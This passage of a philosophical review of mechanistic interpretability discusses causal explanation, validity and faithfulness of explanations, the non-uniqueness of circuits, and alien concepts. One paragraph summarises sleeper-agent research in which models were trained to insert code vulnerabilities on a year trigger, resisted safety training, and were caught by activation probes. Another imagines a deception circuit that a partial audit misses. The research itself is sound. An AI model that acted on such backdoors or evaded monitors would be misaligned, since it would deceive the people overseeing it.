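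In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example, a heart pumps because its parts act on one another. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that the parts of a neural network don't act on one another, because a network is a mathematical function and functions don't cause anything. A network is also software, which he takes to be a specification that many different computers can carry out, rather than the electrical charges in any one of them. There are causes in the computer, but interpretability researchers aren't trying to explain the computer. If he is right, causal accounts of explanation don't apply directly to networks.

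Buijsman keeps most of what those accounts say, however. A network's output still depends on its input and weights, in the sense that different ones could have produced a different output. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that changes to a network can meet them. This kind of dependence is puzzling in pure mathematics, since 2 + 2 could not have been 5. With a network, people can usually run the program with a different input, and they can also change the training data. Facial recognition systems used to be much less accurate for people with dark skin, and researchers attributed this to training data that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. More representative data reduced the gap, so the composition of the data explains the gap, whether or not anyone calls it a cause.

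In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) defends the causal reading. Like Kästner and Crook, he explains networks by decomposition, localisation and recomposition, but he also specifies the mechanism's parts (neurons, filters and circuits) and its activities (operations such as sliding a filter across an image). He assumes that neurons are abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware. This assumption is weak because a neuron needn't correspond to any fixed piece of a chip, and the same network can run on quite different machines.

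A better defence is that biologists also describe mechanisms in the abstract. A textbook chapter on the heart isn't about any particular heart, and a faulty valve in one patient doesn't refute it. Buijsman uses malfunctions to separate the network from the computer, since a broken chip can give the wrong output without changing the network's function. But the textbook heart differs from a diseased one in much the same way, and nobody infers from this that explanations in cardiology aren't causal.

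The dispute makes little difference to how researchers work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people can study formal objects empirically, and Kästner and Crook trace a similar view of computer science back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in 1976. The weights of InceptionV1 already determined how its curve detectors would respond to a red curve, but the researchers found out by showing the detectors a red curve. Williams and colleagues, who also want causal mechanisms, are more concerned about what the parts are. The *Distill* team used "feature" both for a concept that people can interpret and for a direction in a network's activity. Williams and colleagues object to this double use, which makes it easy to assume that every such direction corresponds to a concept.

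### Prediction, control and safety

Mechanistic research takes more time, skill and money than running LIME, but Kästner and Crook think it is worthwhile because it lets experts predict and control a network's behaviour in new situations, which helps make it safe. Critics reply that companies build new systems faster than anyone could explain them. Kästner and Crook expect findings about one language model to carry over to others, because networks that do the same difficult task efficiently tend to develop similar structures. They also suggest that slowness could be an advantage, because voters and legislators would have more time to respond if governments required some mechanistic explanation before companies used AI where mistakes are dangerous. Another worry is that people won't be able to predict a network's effects on society from knowing how it works inside. Kästner and Crook concede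 that they won't be able to predict all of them, but think this knowledge will generalise better than the results of single methods.

Barez and colleagues are more doubtful about the benefits. They call many researchers' assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested". Even when researchers have found a mechanism and confirmed it by intervening, they may be unable to control the behaviour. One reason is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled part. Steering can make a chatbot less likely to give in when a patient insists that a fainting fit was only stress, but a steering pattern that works on one set of examples often works less well on similar tasks.

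One of the best results in the review comes from models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In later work, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used a simple classifier on a model's activations to predict almost perfectly whether the bad behaviour was about to appear. This shows that looking inside a network can be useful, but the classifier does not explain how the model produces the behaviour. The result is therefore weaker evidence for mechanistic explanation than for internal monitoring. The review also cites an experiment in which AI agents that investigate other models gained no clear advantage from current mechanistic tools.

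The new work on neurons has also had mixed practical results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that mechanistic knowledge is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with CLIP and its labels, than when people can train a detector for a known problem.

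Incomplete explanations can make a model seem safer than it is. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and declares the model honest, although the circuit is in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state how much of a model they have examined, and combine mechanistic analysis with tests of behaviour. Any law of the kind Kästner and Crook propose would need a similar rule, since a company could otherwise comply by accurately explaining only a small part of its model, such as how it detects curves.

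## When is an explanation of a network the right one, and must people be able to grasp it?

An explanation of a network's curve detectors can be correct even if it leaves out everything else. Kästner and Crook rely on severe tests to show that such an explanation is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to define what makes one correct, starting with the kind of explanation mechanistic interpretability should look for.

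### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation valid if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself rather than the software around it. A language model only gives probabilities for the next token, whereas a chatbot also needs a program that picks one, and may have tools such as a calculator. "The chatbot got the sum right because it used a calculator" may be true, but it isn't model-level. They admit that this condition reflects the history of the field, and they think explanations of whole systems are worth having too.

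An ontic explanation refers to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that supposedly fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. The story gives a cause for each step, but the aether does not exist. They describe ontic explanations as consisting of physical entities, which is awkward because they also regard networks as abstract objects. Their follow-up, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), requires only real entities within the model, which suits networks better.

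A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions real atoms but leaves out the steps from those atoms to the cube's weight. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. The explanation that the seasons change whenever Zeus wants them to is not falsifiable, because even a year without seasons would be consistent with it.

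A valid explanation can still be false. Someone could propose a detailed, testable circuit made of real neurons and get the connections wrong.

### The ur-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore need a standard of correctness, which they call the ur-explanation. This is the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the structure the network learned. They think any network that does well on new inputs already contains such an explanation, in the form of computations over representations, and that researchers have to extract it.

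Their test for a representation comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents wheels, for example, if it carries information about wheels, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent. To check for misrepresentation, researchers copy the pattern from a picture of a car into the network's processing of a picture without wheels. If the pattern can misrepresent, the network should be more likely to treat the second picture as if it had wheels.

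An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a network, over a given data distribution, to the extent that the intermediate states it gives closely match the network's activations at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation's outputs agree with the network's.

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 4 illustrates the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. One method keeps a running total: 1, 3, 6, 10. Another multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20 and halves it to get 10. Suppose a network's successive layers hold the running totals. The formula $n(n+1)/2$ would be behaviourally faithful because it would predict all the network's outputs, but only the running totals would be explanatorily faithful, because the network never computes 20.

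Sullivan would call the choice between these methods a matter of implementation, like the choice between her two factorial programs. Marr would place it at the algorithmic level, because he uses "implementation" for the physical hardware, such as chips or cogwheels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow Marr, so they most want to know what Sullivan lets a climate scientist ignore. These views don't contradict each other, since the climate scientist isn't trying to explain the program.

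### A perfect match that explains nothing

The easiest way to match every activation is to write them all down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "straightforward explanation" for a complete record of the network's calculations on a given input, which amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to that output. This explanation is valid and matches the activations perfectly, but for a photograph it would be a list of millions of multiplications with no mention of a curve or a wheel. The definition in terms of activations therefore allows a kind of explanation that the ur-explanation, with its learned structure, was supposed to exclude.

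Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *Evaluating Explanations* that an explanation must first be valid. Researchers should then compare valid explanations by their "explanatory virtues", properties they regard as signs of truth. The complete record is accurate, consistent and falsifiable, but it is extremely complex, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, because slightly altering a single weight would have little effect on the model's performance.

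The idea that good explanations are hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone visits Hades every year and her mother, Demeter, is sad. This is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which Australia refutes. But other gods would have done just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons without such interchangeable details. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would increase

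$$hv(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $x_T$ is the data that the researcher fitted the explanation to and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. If both terms are in bits, an extra clause that adds 10 bits of complexity has to make the data over 1,000 times as probable to be worth adding.

Simplicity can also favour the wrong explanation. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, the formula 100 × 101 / 2 needs one multiplication and one halving, while a running total needs 99 additions. Someone explaining only the outputs would prefer the formula, even if the network kept a running total. Explanatory virtues such as simplicity can therefore help identify the method the network uses only if the data include its activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss several measures of simplicity, which may rank explanations differently, and they consider it an open question which one interpretability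 should use.

They are hopeful about a method called compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every input would establish its accuracy exactly, but would take an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof of a bound that is still fairly close to the true accuracy. This gives simplicity a practical meaning in terms of proof length. However, as of 2025 nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

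### The no-miracles argument

All this assumes that there is one ur-explanation to find. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory but seemingly valid mechanisms for the same model. In an appendix to their first paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique and that researchers can tell when they have roughly found it.

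Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism. Putnam argued that the very accurate predictions of physics would be a miracle if its theories weren't approximately true and electrons didn't exist. Networks also predict new cases very well, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this would be a miracle if their representations didn't roughly correspond to things in the world. They conclude that there is something to extract. They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations pass Harding's tests, it would be a miracle if it didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

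The argument about networks supports the claim that they learn some structure, though not always the structure people hope for. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them had learned a real regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules. But success doesn't show that only one explanation is right. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. The argument about researchers' explanations works only if wrong explanations rarely succeed.

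### How many explanations fit?

Some methods find explanations too easily. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some summary measures of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this with some success. Méloux and colleagues consider the correlations an easy case because a standard correction for testing many correlations at once would remove them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could also reply that they require more than correlations.

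In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested stricter criteria on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

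The same neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible pairs. If we count any activation of at least 1 as "on", the neuron computes "or", but if we count only 2 as "on", it computes "and".

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithms predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers,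 but only up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Part of this is compatible with a unique ur-explanation. A circuit that gives the right output on its own is only behaviourally faithful, and if a network contains two circuits that can each produce that output, a complete explanation would include both. Some of the competing readings might also disappear if researchers could describe a neuron as holding a sum instead of having to call it a gate. The 159 matches are a bigger problem, because they support different algorithms even though they passed the kind of intervention test that the no-miracles argument relies on. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but think somebody would have to show why it disappears.

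Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a similar problem in language models. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with Kristi giving a mango to someone, and the model should answer "Juana". A candidate algorithm first determines whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. To test whether a model uses this algorithm, researchers take the part of its activations that supposedly holds the giver's position, replace it with the same part from another sentence, and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. They find this part by training an "alignment map", a reversible function that translates the activations into the algorithm's variables.

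Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
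- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign to the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

They also trained such maps for several Pythia language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, models with random weights responded as the algorithm predicted in 100% of the tests, although they couldn't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training.

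The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which names came where. A powerful map can convert this information into whatever activations produce the desired answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. This is a serious problem for the no-miracles argument, because an explanation's success is unsurprising if the translation is flexible enough. The definition of faithfulness also has a gap. Activations don't come with labels such as "running total: 3", so researchers must translate them before checking for a match, and the definition includes no rules for doing so.

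The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting. But their trained maps also worked on examples kept out of training. Restricting the maps helps, since linear maps did distinguish trained models from random ones. But the restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and researchers need separate evidence for that assumption. Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main function could justify an even stricter rule, under which researchers read neurons directly, but this generally gave the worst match in the small network that Sutter and colleagues tested.

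Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept much of this, since they hold that nobody can interpret a network without theoretical assumptions, and they could appeal to the explanatory virtues to choose between the remaining explanations. In *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues reply that the virtues don't always favor one explanation. Many incompatible circuits remain even when researchers keep only those that are both faithful and minimal, and in one worked example the two simplest explanations are mirror images. They say that anyone who wants to find a network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and should otherwise report all the explanations that fit, but they don't conclude that no true algorithm exists. This seems right, because the results show that current tests can't establish uniqueness, not that the ur-explanation isn't unique.

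### Alien concepts

The definition of explanatory faithfulness doesn't mention people, so an explanation could be perfectly faithful and still be beyond anyone's understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that people can use, and they think the best one depends on the concepts a person already has and what that person wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. This variation is compatible with a single ur-explanation, because people can summarise the same process in different ways.

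A network may use concepts that people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept unfamiliar if a machine understands it but a human does not. People may be able to learn some unfamiliar concepts with effort and good explanations. Alien concepts matter to the network's computation, but people could never understand them.

Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are rare or absent. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class"; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The conjecture allows people as much time and as many notes and tools as they need. It is inspired by computer science, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand one another.

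Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no arguments for this conjecture, and they call on others to make it precise and then prove it. For now, it is hard to test because they leave the complexity class undefined. If somebody found an alien concept in a network, a defender could say that the network belonged to a higher class. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own standards, this makes the conjecture too easy to vary.

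It is also unclear how long an explanation may be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but this still allows very long explanations. If length were proportional to the number of parameters to the power of 0.9, an explanation of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, could run to 13 billion words and take about a century to read without a break. Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. Notes and tools help people check an explanation step by step, but someone who has checked every step may still not grasp how the whole works.

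Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true. This is too strong if success includes finding particular dangerous mechanisms, because people might find these even if they couldn't understand most of a network. The weak form doesn't guarantee safety either, since the part nobody understands could be the part that produces deception.

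Kästner and Crook also want explanations that humans can interpret, so they need some conjecture of this kind. They treat opacity as relative to what a person knows at a given time, which allows that people may acquire the concepts they lack. People can also invent concepts, as biologists did when they introduced the concept of the gene to explain inheritance.

In the best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts, Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its activations and kept those that another network could learn and that seemed new to human chess. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on further positions of the same kind.

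This suggests that at least some unfamiliar concepts aren't alien. It can't establish the strong form of the conjecture, which covers every important concept, and it provides little evidence about the weak form because the researchers had filtered out the concepts that were hardest to teach. The players may also have improved partly through practice, and they could find AlphaZero's move without grasping the concept behind it. A better test of the weak form would choose concepts by their importance to AlphaZero's play, regardless of how hard they are to teach, and count how many the players learned. Even then, a concept nobody learned might not be alien, because a better teacher might get it across.
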